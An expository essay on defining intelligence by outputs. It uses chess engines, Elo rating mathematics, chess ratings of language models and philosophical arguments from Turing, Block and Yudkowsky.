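# Defining intelligence by results: the chess engine example and its critics

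## What the definition claims

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The best engines play far better than any person. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that their free engine, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion even if he had a thousand times as much thinking time. Stockfish has become much stronger since.

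The output view defines a system's intelligence in a domain as the quality of its outputs there, whatever mechanism produces them. A domain is a set of tasks with a shared criterion of success, such as chess under its standard rules. By this definition, the chess engine is more intelligent at chess than any human, and nothing in its code could change that. The rival process view holds that intelligence depends partly on the information processing behind the behaviour. Another rival, the learning view, which the AI researcher François Chollet defends, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

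Some writers adopt the output view mainly for convenience. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of advanced AI, attaches the word "intelligence" to capabilities "rather than to specific internal processes" and calls this the easy route. It concedes that a machine doing world-class science might not be "truly intelligent" under some definitions, but uses the word anyway because the machine's effect on the world would be enormous either way.

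### How an engine chooses a move

In chess, two players take turns moving, and each tries to checkmate the other by trapping their king. There is no luck after the choice of who starts, and both players can see the whole position. A machine could therefore play perfectly in principle, by listing every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards to find which moves win. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed why this is impractical in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty moves a side gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine checking a million lines of play per second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

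Shannon's alternative was to look ahead a limited distance and then estimate. Looking ahead through possible moves and replies is called search, and the estimate of how good a position is for each side is called evaluation. A crude evaluation adds up the pieces, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Shannon's sample formula also takes account of weak pawns and of mobility, meaning the number of legal moves a side has. Without its term for the king, and with his three kinds of weak pawn gathered into W, it reads:

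f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(W − W′) + 0.1(M − M′)

The plain letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns, weak pawns and legal moves, and the letters with a dash count Black's. A positive total favours White. Shannon offered the last two weights as rough guesses.

His worked example shows how search uses these numbers. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. The worst outcomes after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White chooses the first. Programmers call this rule minimax, and it extends to any depth by working back from the furthest positions.

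The number of positions grows exponentially with search depth, so plain minimax soon becomes slow, as a tutorial on the chess site Lichess explains. Engines save time by abandoning a move once they have seen enough to reject it. In Shannon's example, White has one move that guarantees +1. Black has a reply worth −7 to White's second option, so the engine can reject that option without checking Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, does not change which move the engine chooses. An engine can also misjudge a position if it evaluates it in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, but that lead lasts only one move. The search therefore has to continue until the exchange is over.

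The strongest engine now is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's build log *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, over the previous version. An earlier 2026 build won the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating the engine Reckless 59 to 41 in a hundred-game final. That was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

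Shannon would recognise Stockfish's search but not its evaluation. A neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions has replaced the hand-written formula, which the developers deleted in August 2023. The project's documentation, Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network. Under the output view, those 250 points are the full gain in the engine's intelligence at chess, and it makes no further difference that the program now relies on training instead of human rules of thumb.

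### The definition in full

The claim that one system is better at chess than another is incomplete without a domain, a criterion of success, a range of opponents or tasks, and a limit on resources such as time and hardware. Let *s*(A, *t*) be system A's expected score against opponent *t* under that limit, and let V(A) be the average of those scores over the range. On the output view, A is more intelligent than B in that domain, relative to those choices, exactly when V(A) > V(B). The definition of V does not refer to how A works, so two systems that would respond identically throughout the test get the same score.

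The choices can change the ranking considerably. In 1914 the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did. It could match any grandmaster in that ending but could not play a full game of chess. The range of opponents matters too. Shannon (1950) pointed out in a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, that a machine which always makes the same move in the same position will lose again to anyone who has beaten it once and repeats the same moves. Its average result against first-time opponents would therefore overstate its ability.

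Resources matter most. With no limit on time, the program that calculates every line to the end would rank first, although in practice it would never finish calculating its first move. Shannon also imagined a contest between a chess program and its designer. Given several weeks for each move, the designer could apply the program's own method at greater depth and win. With equal time, the program would win because it is faster and more accurate. The output view therefore ranks the two in opposite orders, even though neither has changed. A defender can accept this, because "more intelligent at chess" was always short for "more intelligent at chess under a given time limit".

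The criterion can also be the quality of individual moves rather than the result of the game. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) count a system as skilled at chess if, across the positions presented to it, it picks a move likely to lead to victory more than a chosen percentage of the time. The two criteria usually agree, but strong players sometimes choose a slightly inferior move to steer an opponent into unfamiliar positions. Such a move lowers the player's count of good moves but may help win the game.

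Definitions like this have a long history. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's is "the ability to solve hard problems", and the psychologist Edwin Boring's equates intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's includes the resource limit, with time as one of the resources. The collection also contains rivals, such as Roger Schank's "getting better over time", which is close to the learning view. Legg and Hutter's own definition requires success in "a wide range of environments", and an engine that can only play chess would do badly by that standard. The output view of chess makes a narrower claim, only about how intelligent the engine is at chess.

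Even Sritriratanarak and Garcia, who want a definition that an observer could test from inputs and outputs alone, treat skill at chess as only part of intelligence. Their full formula adds terms for learning and for the accuracy of the system's internal model of the world. They admit that they have no method for measuring these terms, and it is odd to include an internal model in a definition that was supposed to ignore what happens inside the system.

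### Two senses of "intelligent"

Much of the philosophical argument about outputs concerns the Turing test, which measures something different from a chess match. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong. The questions can be about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem that the respondent solves in fifteen seconds, and an addition question that the respondent gets wrong after pausing for half a minute.

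The wrong sum helps the machine pass the test, because its answers have to seem like a person's and perfect arithmetic would give it away. Chess has no such requirement, so an engine can win with moves better than any human would play.

The word "intelligent" also shifts its meaning between the two cases. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), notes that people discussing the Turing test use it to mean something like "the possession of thought or reason", rather than in the comparative sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His example is someone of very low ability with a photographic memory who recites brilliant philosophical replies that other people wrote for him. He is not intelligent compared with other people. But if he wants to seem clever and believes that memorising the replies will achieve this, he has thoughts and reasons, and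 so is intelligent in the sense used in discussions of the Turing test.

A chess engine may be the opposite case. Its results rank it above every human at chess, in the comparative sense, but don't show whether it thinks at all. Shannon expected a successful chess program to force people either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or to narrow their concept of thinking. Someone who distinguishes the two senses can avoid that choice by accepting the ranking and treating whether the engine thinks as a separate question.

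A critic can object that calling the engine more intelligent presupposes that it can be intelligent at all. A thermostat cannot be more honest than a judge, because it is not the sort of thing that can be honest. Other comparatives carry no such condition, since the shorter of two tall men is still shorter. If "intelligent at chess" works like "strong at chess", the output view is very hard to deny, but it may only give skill a grander name. If it works like "honest", chess results alone cannot settle whether the engine is intelligent. I think much of the disagreement about the engine is over which of these readings is right, and further match results would not resolve it.

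### From passing a test to having a capacity

Defenders of the output view also have to specify whether they mean the outputs a system has produced or the ones it would or could produce. Block works through these options for the Turing test to give his opponents' position its strongest form before he attacks it.

The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the test when someone administers it. By this definition the test could never be wrong, even about a machine that failed because of a loose cable or passed by luck. Block therefore replaces passing with a disposition to pass, meaning a standing tendency, so that a single result is only evidence of the tendency. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, gives a further reason for the change: something can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it.

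The human judge can also be unreliable. An expert might recognize an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and mark it down, while a novice might fall for a simple trick. ELIZA, a short program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock questions, fooled many people in brief conversations. Block removes the judge by supposing that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anybody's opinion, though he doubts this is possible. Chess doesn't require this assumption because its rules determine who has won.

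A definition based on dispositions still excludes some intelligent beings. A paralysed person has no tendency to answer, and a machine might keep quiet because it believes that acting intelligently is against its interest. So Block revises the definition again, replacing dispositions with capacities. A system with a disposition produces a certain output whenever it gets a certain input, while a system with a capacity need do so only when its internal state is right, that is, when it is in working order and suitably motivated. He finally defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

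Shannon remarks that a designer annoyed at losing could weaken the chess program by reducing how far it looks ahead. The weakened program tends to play badly, but it would play well with the old setting restored, so it is natural to say that it has kept the capacity. Block, however, warns against crediting a thing with every capacity it might have after some alteration. Any laptop would play superb chess if its owner installed Stockfish, but without Stockfish it has almost no capacity for chess. The output view therefore needs a rule about which changes leave the same system in place, and match results do not provide one.

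### Evidence, measure or definition

Good outputs could be evidence of intelligence, a measure of it, or what it consists in. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and objections to the strongest often don't refute the other two.

The evidence claim is only that strong play makes it more likely that a system is intelligent. Even a famous hoax satisfies it. The Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine, toured Europe in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries with a human chess master hidden inside. Spectators who inferred from its moves that something intelligent was at work were right, though they were wrong to think it was the machine. New facts can always overturn evidence of this kind, but the evidence can also accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* observes that success in many long sessions against varied and skilled participants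 counts for much more than success in a single short one.

To measure intelligence, scores must also rank systems correctly. Too few games or poorly chosen opponents can spoil a measurement, but that doesn't show that play is worthless as evidence. Even a good measure can be distinct from what it measures, as a thermometer reading is distinct from temperature. Block takes roughly this position. He says that watching a machine play chess is a better way to find out whether it plays well than giving it a Turing test. But he holds that performance is evidence of an underlying mental competence, and he repeats the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that calling psychology a behavioural science is like calling physics the science of meter readings.

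The output view proper makes the strongest claim, that being intelligent at chess is nothing more than playing it well. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, even one that nobody could build. Block's best-known argument, about a machine that converses by looking up prepared replies in a vast list, is an attempt at such a counterexample. It does not count against the evidence claim. As *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* points out, anyone who denies that success in the imitation game logically guarantees intelligence can say that the lookup machine has none.

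Other objections apply only to the claim that good outputs are necessary for intelligence. An intelligent creature might fail the Turing test because it refuses to pretend to be human. That is a problem for the claim that all intelligent things pass, but not for the claim that all things that pass are intelligent. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and fail his game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that he treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not as a definition. In a 1952 radio broadcast, quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

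The output view of chess offers a definition of intelligence, which Turing did not, but its claim is narrower than his because it covers only one game and only the comparative sense of the word. Block aimed his counterexample at claims about whether a machine thinks. To use it against the chess claim, a critic must also show that a machine that found perfect moves in a list would not even be better at chess, in the sense that matters, than the people it beat.

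## How chess results become a rating

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. A plain average score, like the V in the output view's definition, depends heavily on the opponents, since scoring 70% against beginners is much easier than scoring 70% against grandmasters. Elo's method accounts for this by giving every player a number and using the gap between two players' numbers to predict the score between them.

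### The formula

Suppose that A's rating is d points higher than B's. A's expected score is the average number of points A should take per game, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Equally rated players have d = 0 and expect half a point each per game. A player rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91 points (1/1.1), ten times the opponent's expected score. Each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

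After a game, each player's rating moves in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction:

new rating = old rating + K(S − E)

S is the actual score, and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings change. If K is 20, a common value, and a player rated 1600 plays one rated 1800, the lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24. That player gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 rating points, for a win, gains about 5 for a draw, and loses about 5 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a player keeps scoring higher than expected, their rating rises until their expected score matches their actual results.

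Stockfish 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than Stockfish 18, which is a small lead by this measure. With d = 44, the power of ten is 10<sup>−0.11</sup>, or 0.776, so E = 1/1.776, about 0.56. In a hundred-game match, the new version should win by roughly 56 points to 44.

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to a chess-playing neural network. They rated the result, QUEEN, at 2697, and GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, at 2071. A lead of 626 points is close to total dominance. The formula gives QUEEN 1/1.027, which they report as a win rate of 97.4%. This is actually an expected score, so 95 wins and 5 draws in a hundred games would give almost the same figure.

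Updating after every game suits people, who improve and decline. A program stays as it is until someone changes it, so testers usually gather all its games and look for the single rating that fits them best. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, treat the opponents' ratings as fixed and solve for the R at which the total expected score equals the total actual score:

Σ (S<sub>i</sub> − E<sub>i</sub>(R)) = 0

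This R is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rating that makes the observed results most probable. Its standard error is 1/√I, where I is (ln 10/400)<sup>2</sup> times the sum of E(1 − E) over all the games. Games between evenly matched players add the most to I, and games whose result is nearly certain add almost nothing.

QUEEN's rating rests on 32 games, four against each of eight engines. With those engines' ratings, the error formula gives a 95% margin of about 160 points either way for QUEEN and about 180 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The lead could plausibly be from about 390 to 870 points, and the expected score from 90% to 99%. The expected score is also an indirect prediction, because both ratings come from games against the engines, not from a match between the two models.

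The method cannot rate a player who loses every game, because a lower rating always fits the results better. A small model called C1-4B lost all 32 of its games, and Bhaskar and colleagues list its rating as 514 with an asterisk. Two stripped-down versions of QUEEN have the same starred rating. LLM Chess, the public leaderboard for Kolasani and colleagues' test, leaves the rating blank in such cases.

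### What the number leaves open

Elo's formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, which gives each player a positive strength π and sets A's chance of beating B at π<sub>A</sub>/(π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>). Setting the Elo rating R to 400 log<sub>10</sub> π makes the two formulas equivalent. Doubling every player's π adds about 120 points to every Elo rating but changes none of the chances. Since only differences between ratings affect the chances, whoever sets up a scale has to choose an anchor, a player or group of players whose rating they set themselves.

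A player who picks legal moves at random can get very different ratings depending on the anchor. chessbenchllm, a website that ranks language models on the scale of the chess site Lichess, assigns such a player 400, because Lichess gives no rating lower than that. Kolasani and colleagues had such a player play 4,000 games against a weak engine and arrived at a rating of −122 on the scale of a different site, Chess.com.

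A rating, like any ranking on the output view, holds only for a given time limit and given hardware. Four of QUEEN's eight opponents were copies of Stockfish that differed only in how many positions they could search before moving. Stockfish was rated 1978 with 10 positions, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. That range of 860 points is larger than the gap between QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol. For language models, the corresponding limit is how much reasoning they write out before answering. In chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, GPT-5.6-Sol is rated 1225 with low reasoning effort and 1587 with high.

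The formula assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A beats B by three points to one, and B beats C by the same margin, A should beat C by nine to one. But results can be circular. If A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A, all three have the same total. The best-fitting ratings are then equal and wrongly predict 50% in every pairing. The output view can still rank the three once the range of opponents is fixed, but the ranking depends on how many of each kind of player that range includes. For example, adding a second player just like B puts A first.

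Circles can arise when one player's style exploits a particular weakness in another's. Chessbenchllm's author expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when language models played poker. GPT-5 mini finished last of ten by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished eighth.

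As players approach perfect play, more games are drawn and ratings bunch together. An engine that wins one game in ten against another and draws the rest scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points. A club player who wins 55 games and loses 45 against a rival has the same lead. Stockfish's developers therefore also count game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18. If most decided pairs finish 1.5 to 0.5, a 56% score corresponds to roughly 38% of pairs won, 12% lost and 50% level. The same kind of results can therefore look like a large improvement in the pair count and a small one in Elo.

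### Four ratings for o3

OpenAI's language model o3, released in April 2025, soon had four very different chess ratings. Kolasani and colleagues rated it 758. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen put it at about 1200 while commentating on its 4–0 win over xAI's Grok 4, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. Kaggle, the Google-owned competition site that staged the match, published an estimated human rating of 1686, listed in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, reporting on Kaggle's later tests, gave it 1009.

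| Rating | Source | Anchor | Games | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | Kolasani and colleagues | Engine levels with estimated Chess.com ratings | 197 against one engine | Low reasoning effort, always Black, legal moves on request, no record of earlier moves |
| About 1200 | Carlsen, in TechRadar | Carlsen's sense of human ratings | Four against Grok 4 | Exhibition match |
| 1686 | Kaggle, in Chessdom | Estimated human rating | At least 40 against each rival model | Text only, no tools, no checking of moves |
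| 1009 | Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Weakest model set at 0 | 40 against each of ten models | Earlier moves supplied, no list of legal moves, three retries |

o3's rating of 1009 is low because the scale's zero is set at DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model in the group. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would fit the results equally well. o3 is rated 1009 points above DeepSeek V3.2 and 316 points below the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, but its rating doesn't measure how it would do against a person. To link their scale to outside ratings, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had models play Stockfish at several skill levels, a method they consider less reliable for models outside the range those levels cover.

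o3's rating of 758 comes from games against six levels of the engine Komodo Dragon. The engine's makers estimate the lowest level at 250 on the Chess.com scale and each level after that at 125 points more than the one before. o3 scored 122.5 points in 197 games. The formula predicts that total for a player rated 723, and Kolasani and colleagues added 35 points because o3 always played Black. The average Chess.com user is rated 611 on the same scale.

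o3's results against the six levels imply different ratings, though. Its 82% against level 1 alone implies a rating of 511, while its 72% against level 5 alone implies 913. With about 33 games per level, chance explains some of this difference but probably not all. The levels may be closer in strength than their official ratings suggest, at least when the opponent is a language model. If so, no single rating fits all the results well, and 758 is a compromise between them.

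Kaggle's 1686 is on a different scale. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the leaderboard is based on all-play-all matches, not the streamed knockout, so o3's opponents were other language models. The test setup also differed, since in the *LLM Chess* games o3 had to request the board and the legal moves through a fixed set of commands, with no record of the game so far. Such differences can have very large effects. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves directly into the instructions for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, its score against the random mover rose from 73% to 97%, a gain of about 410 rating points, although each figure comes from only 30 games. It is unclear how much of the 928-point gap between o3's lowest and highest ratings comes from each of scale, effort and setup.

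Carlsen's estimate of 1200 for o3 is one expert's impression of a short match. He put Grok 4 at about 800, and a 400-point gap predicts a score of 3.6 out of 4 for o3. Kaggle's ratings, which put Grok 4 at 1395, predict 3.4. o3 won all four games, which is close to both predictions, so the result doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

A fifth rating, from chessbenchllm, is 1334, with a 95% interval from 1079 to 1589. Someone who holds the output view can accept all five ratings as true of o3, each relative to its own scale and test, but cannot quote any one of them alone as o3's intelligence at chess.

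### The newest ratings of language models

In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models on chessbenchllm's list with a rating of 2243. The site converts this to roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make it a strong club player. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 rated games, and its 95% interval ran from 2038 to 2449. Fable 5.2 had played only 11, and its interval of 1637 to 2098 slightly overlaps Gemini 4 Carbon's. GPT-6 Astra had a narrower interval, 1895 to 2096, because it had played 61 games.

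The best language model on the list is about 900 points ahead of o3, which is nineteen months older. But progress has been uneven. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, has a rating of 1643 and still ranks just above GPT-5.6-Sol, which came out in July 2026.

QUEEN's rating of 2697 is higher than any of these and close to 2730, the Lichess blitz rating of the median grandmaster. QUEEN is a specialized chess system, built around a network that already played at a near-superhuman level. It is still noticeably weaker than Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions a move, which an ordinary computer can search in a small fraction of a second.

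Chessbenchllm's list and the QUEEN tests both rate three models at high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 on the list and 2201 in the tests. The ratings differ much more for two OpenAI models: GPT-5.6-Sol has 1587 and 2071, and GPT-5.6-Luna has 735 and 1822. A difference in anchors cannot explain these uneven gaps, because moving the anchor would shift all three models by the same amount. Chance is also unlikely, since the margins of error do not overlap for the two Sol ratings or for the two Luna ratings. The remaining possible explanations are the opponents and the test setup. For example, the QUEEN games began from two fixed openings, while on chessbenchllm a model forfeits the game after a second illegal attempt at the same move. Depending on the test, GPT-5.6-Sol is either slightly weaker or very much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro at chess.

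### Scoring the moves instead

A result captures very little of what happens in a game, since a forty-move win counts as a single 1. The alternative is to have a strong engine evaluate every move, usually by measuring centipawn loss (a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn). For each move, the engine compares its evaluation of the best available move with its evaluation of the move played. The player's score is the average difference, and lower is better.

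Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, describes the main weakness of this measure, which is that the same loss matters far more in a level position than in a winning one. Lichess deals with the problem by converting centipawns into a chance of winning. If a position is worth c centipawns to a player, the formula gives that player

Win% = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368208c</sup>)

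A drop in evaluation from 0 to −200 centipawns cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 32%. The same 200-centipawn loss from +900 to +700 cuts it only from 96.5% to 93%. Lichess counts a drop of at least 10 percentage points as an inaccuracy, 20 as a mistake and 30 as a blunder, so it marks the first drop as an inaccuracy and doesn't flag the second.

Modest differences in move quality compound over a game, which helps explain how large rating gaps arise. On 1,000 positions from human games, Bhaskar and colleagues found that QUEEN avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 86.8%. (Their threshold for a mistake was 10 percentage points, while Lichess's is 20.) If mistakes occurred independently, QUEEN would play forty moves without one in about 31% of games, and GPT-5.6-Sol in about 0.3%.

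Move quality can also distinguish players whose game results give them the same rating. C1-4B and the two stripped-down versions of QUEEN all have the starred rating of 514. On a set of tactical puzzles, C1-4B's first move avoided a mistake 43% of the time, compared with 10% and 1% for the other two. Puzzles also require no opponent, so people and programs can take the same test. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave a set of hard puzzles to rated human players, the two best solved 75%.

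But more accurate moves don't always lead to much better results. In one trial, Kolasani and colleagues gave o4-mini a record of the earlier moves, and its blunders against the random mover fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. Its score rose only from 73% to 77%, because its problem was finishing games. In the standard version of the test, o4-mini was seldom in danger of losing, but more than half its games were draws, many of them because it stalemated its opponent or reached the move limit before it could force checkmate.

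Ismail's "Game Intelligence" score combines the result of a game, the size of the player's mistakes as measured by an engine, and usually the opponent's Elo rating. It is scaled like an IQ test, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In elite games, Bobby Fischer, Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov tie for first at 157, although their accuracy differs. By the engine's measure, Fischer lost an average of 0.75 points a game through mistakes, compared with 0.71 for Kasparov and 0.66 for Carlsen. Ismail suggests that Fischer's less accurate moves led his opponents to make more errors. He also notes that the engine's first choice often leads only to a draw at this level, because elite players prepare with engines and already know it.

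A defender of the output view should judge quality by results rather than accuracy, since the rules of chess award points for checkmate and none for accuracy. By that measure, Fischer's risky moves were good against the opponents he had, even if a perfect opponent would have punished them. Accuracy is still useful evidence of quality, especially when games are few or the opponents are much too weak.

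### When the player is stronger than the judge

A score for move quality is only as reliable as the engine that produces it. There is little risk of error when Stockfish, searching a million positions, scores a language model that plays like a club player, but the risk grows as the player's strength approaches the engine's.

In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments. They compared each move with the one an engine restricted to roughly human strength would have played, and used a far stronger engine to evaluate both. The professionals' moves were not necessarily worse when they differed from the restricted engine's choice. Their quicker moves differed more often and were also better. Anyone relying on the restricted engine alone would have marked many good moves as errors.

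In Ismail's data, the best version of Stockfish lost an average of −0.29 points a game through its mistakes, which taken literally means that it played better than perfectly. Ismail attributes this to Stockfish being stronger than the engines used to evaluate its moves. A weaker engine undervalues a deep move at first, then raises its estimate as the consequences appear on the board, and the rise counts as a negative mistake. The negative total suggests that Stockfish was stronger than the evaluating engines, but it is a poor measure of how much stronger.

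Ismail calls a scoring method "gamingproof" if a player cannot raise their expected score by choosing a move they believe to be inferior. His own score may not be gamingproof when the player is stronger than the judge or has a better engine, because such a player could cheat by working out which bad moves the judge will overrate and playing them.

Match results avoid both problems, since even a much weaker player can see that they have been checkmated. Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces, so they offer similar certainty about single moves, but only at the end of the game. In other positions, the only way to check the best engine's moves is to use a stronger engine or give the same one more time.

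A player who wins every game or loses every game has no finite rating, and a long run of wins over weak opponents doesn't show how much stronger the player is. To measure Stockfish 19, its developers needed an opponent that could still win or draw some games against it, so they used Stockfish 18.

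## The case for judging by results

Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his case for judging intelligence by results on a chess example. A weak player can be sure that Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, would beat an ordinary grandmaster, even if the weak player can't guess Kasparov's next move.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers his belief that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is no contender for the world title. He takes this belief to be a prediction that Kasparov will win. It cannot be about particular moves, because in any position Yudkowsky would guess the move that looked best to him, regardless of which player was moving. A vast number of final positions fit the prediction, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it. The more probability Yudkowsky puts on a Kasparov win, the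 better a player he takes Kasparov to be. Elo ratings express the same sort of belief as a number.

Yudkowsky's other example is a drive to the airport. A friend is driving him through a city he doesn't know, and he can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction. He is still confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across the city and had to take a completely different route. Usually a person who can predict the end of a process can also predict the steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same rule gives its state at every minute in between. With the driver, Yudkowsky can predict only the end, and to do that he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

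A player weaker than the chess engine Stockfish can predict that it will win without being able to predict all its moves. Anyone who could predict all its moves unaided could play them and be just as strong.

The argument shows that someone who knows nothing about how a player thinks can still mean something definite and testable by calling the player intelligent, but not that the word means nothing more. Yudkowsky describes the friend's wish and planning ability as facts about the friend's state at the start of the journey. A critic who holds the process view can say that "intelligence" refers to those facts, and that arriving at the airport merely reveals them. A defender of the output view will reply that any driver who reliably got there from any address would deserve the same credit, however they managed it.

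### Optimization power in bits

Two days later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky turned the idea into a quantity. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it reached. The smaller their share of the total, the smaller the target it hit:

optimization power = log<sub>2</sub>(possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

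The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means a target half the size. Suppose a chess position offers 32 legal moves, all of different quality. Finding the best one means hitting a target of 1 in 32, which is worth 5 bits. The second-best move is worth 4 bits, because two moves are at least that good. The sixteenth-best is worth 1 bit, and the worst is worth 0. A player choosing at random averages about 1.3 bits, so always finding the best move scores 3.7 bits above that average. Bits from independent choices add up, so forty perfect choices among 32 options total 200 bits, which corresponds to one sequence in about 10<sup>60</sup>. Moves in a real game are not independent, though, because each one changes which moves are available next.

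The same formula works for whole games, given a baseline for what would happen without skill. If a random mover would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, a win over that opponent counts as about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explicitly includes this baseline as a default distribution over outcomes.

Yudkowsky uses the choice of baseline to explain why people are so hard to impress. Suppose the best of the 32 moves is to recapture a queen. The move is worth 5 bits measured against random play, but only 0.15 bits measured against the expectations of a human observer who finds it obvious and would have given it a 90% chance. Yudkowsky argues that people who complain that machines show no intelligence at all are using a human baseline, which gives almost no credit for anything a person finds easy.

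The measure has awkward consequences because bits depend only on an outcome's rank, not on how much better it is than the others. In a discussion called *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant imagines a problem where half of all solutions have at least 99% of the maximum value. The first bit is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add at most 1% of the maximum. Chess has many positions like this. If 16 of the 32 moves keep a forced win and only the result counts, each of the 16 is worth one bit, and no move is worth the five bits that a uniquely best move would be.

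Another reader, commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared writing ten million identical binary digits with writing ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so it scores 9,999,999 bits, more than the second, even though a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once, but that it would be harder than the second for something that could only try strings and learn whether each one passed.

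That reply is fair, but it means that bits are a poor guide to which of two tasks needs more intelligence. This doesn't undermine the output view of chess, which compares systems only within a domain. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires much more than skill at chess, so he doesn't equate it with bits in a single domain.

A third comment on the post raises a more serious objection. Suppose someone gives the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things that Einstein could not, but he is no cleverer than before. Wealth, strength and luck can all produce unlikely successes, so results measure intelligence only where these advantages are equal or irrelevant. Chess meets this condition unusually well because both sides start with the same pieces, and wealth doesn't change how the pieces move. The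 result depends on the players' moves and on the time and hardware used to choose them.

### Minds built differently

A definition of intelligence that names a mechanism excludes any being that lacks it. If intelligence required neurons, an alien whose brain had none would be unintelligent no matter what it did. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected when an interviewer spoke of computers imitating intelligence. He says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012) that people relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, regardless of whether "what does it is human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

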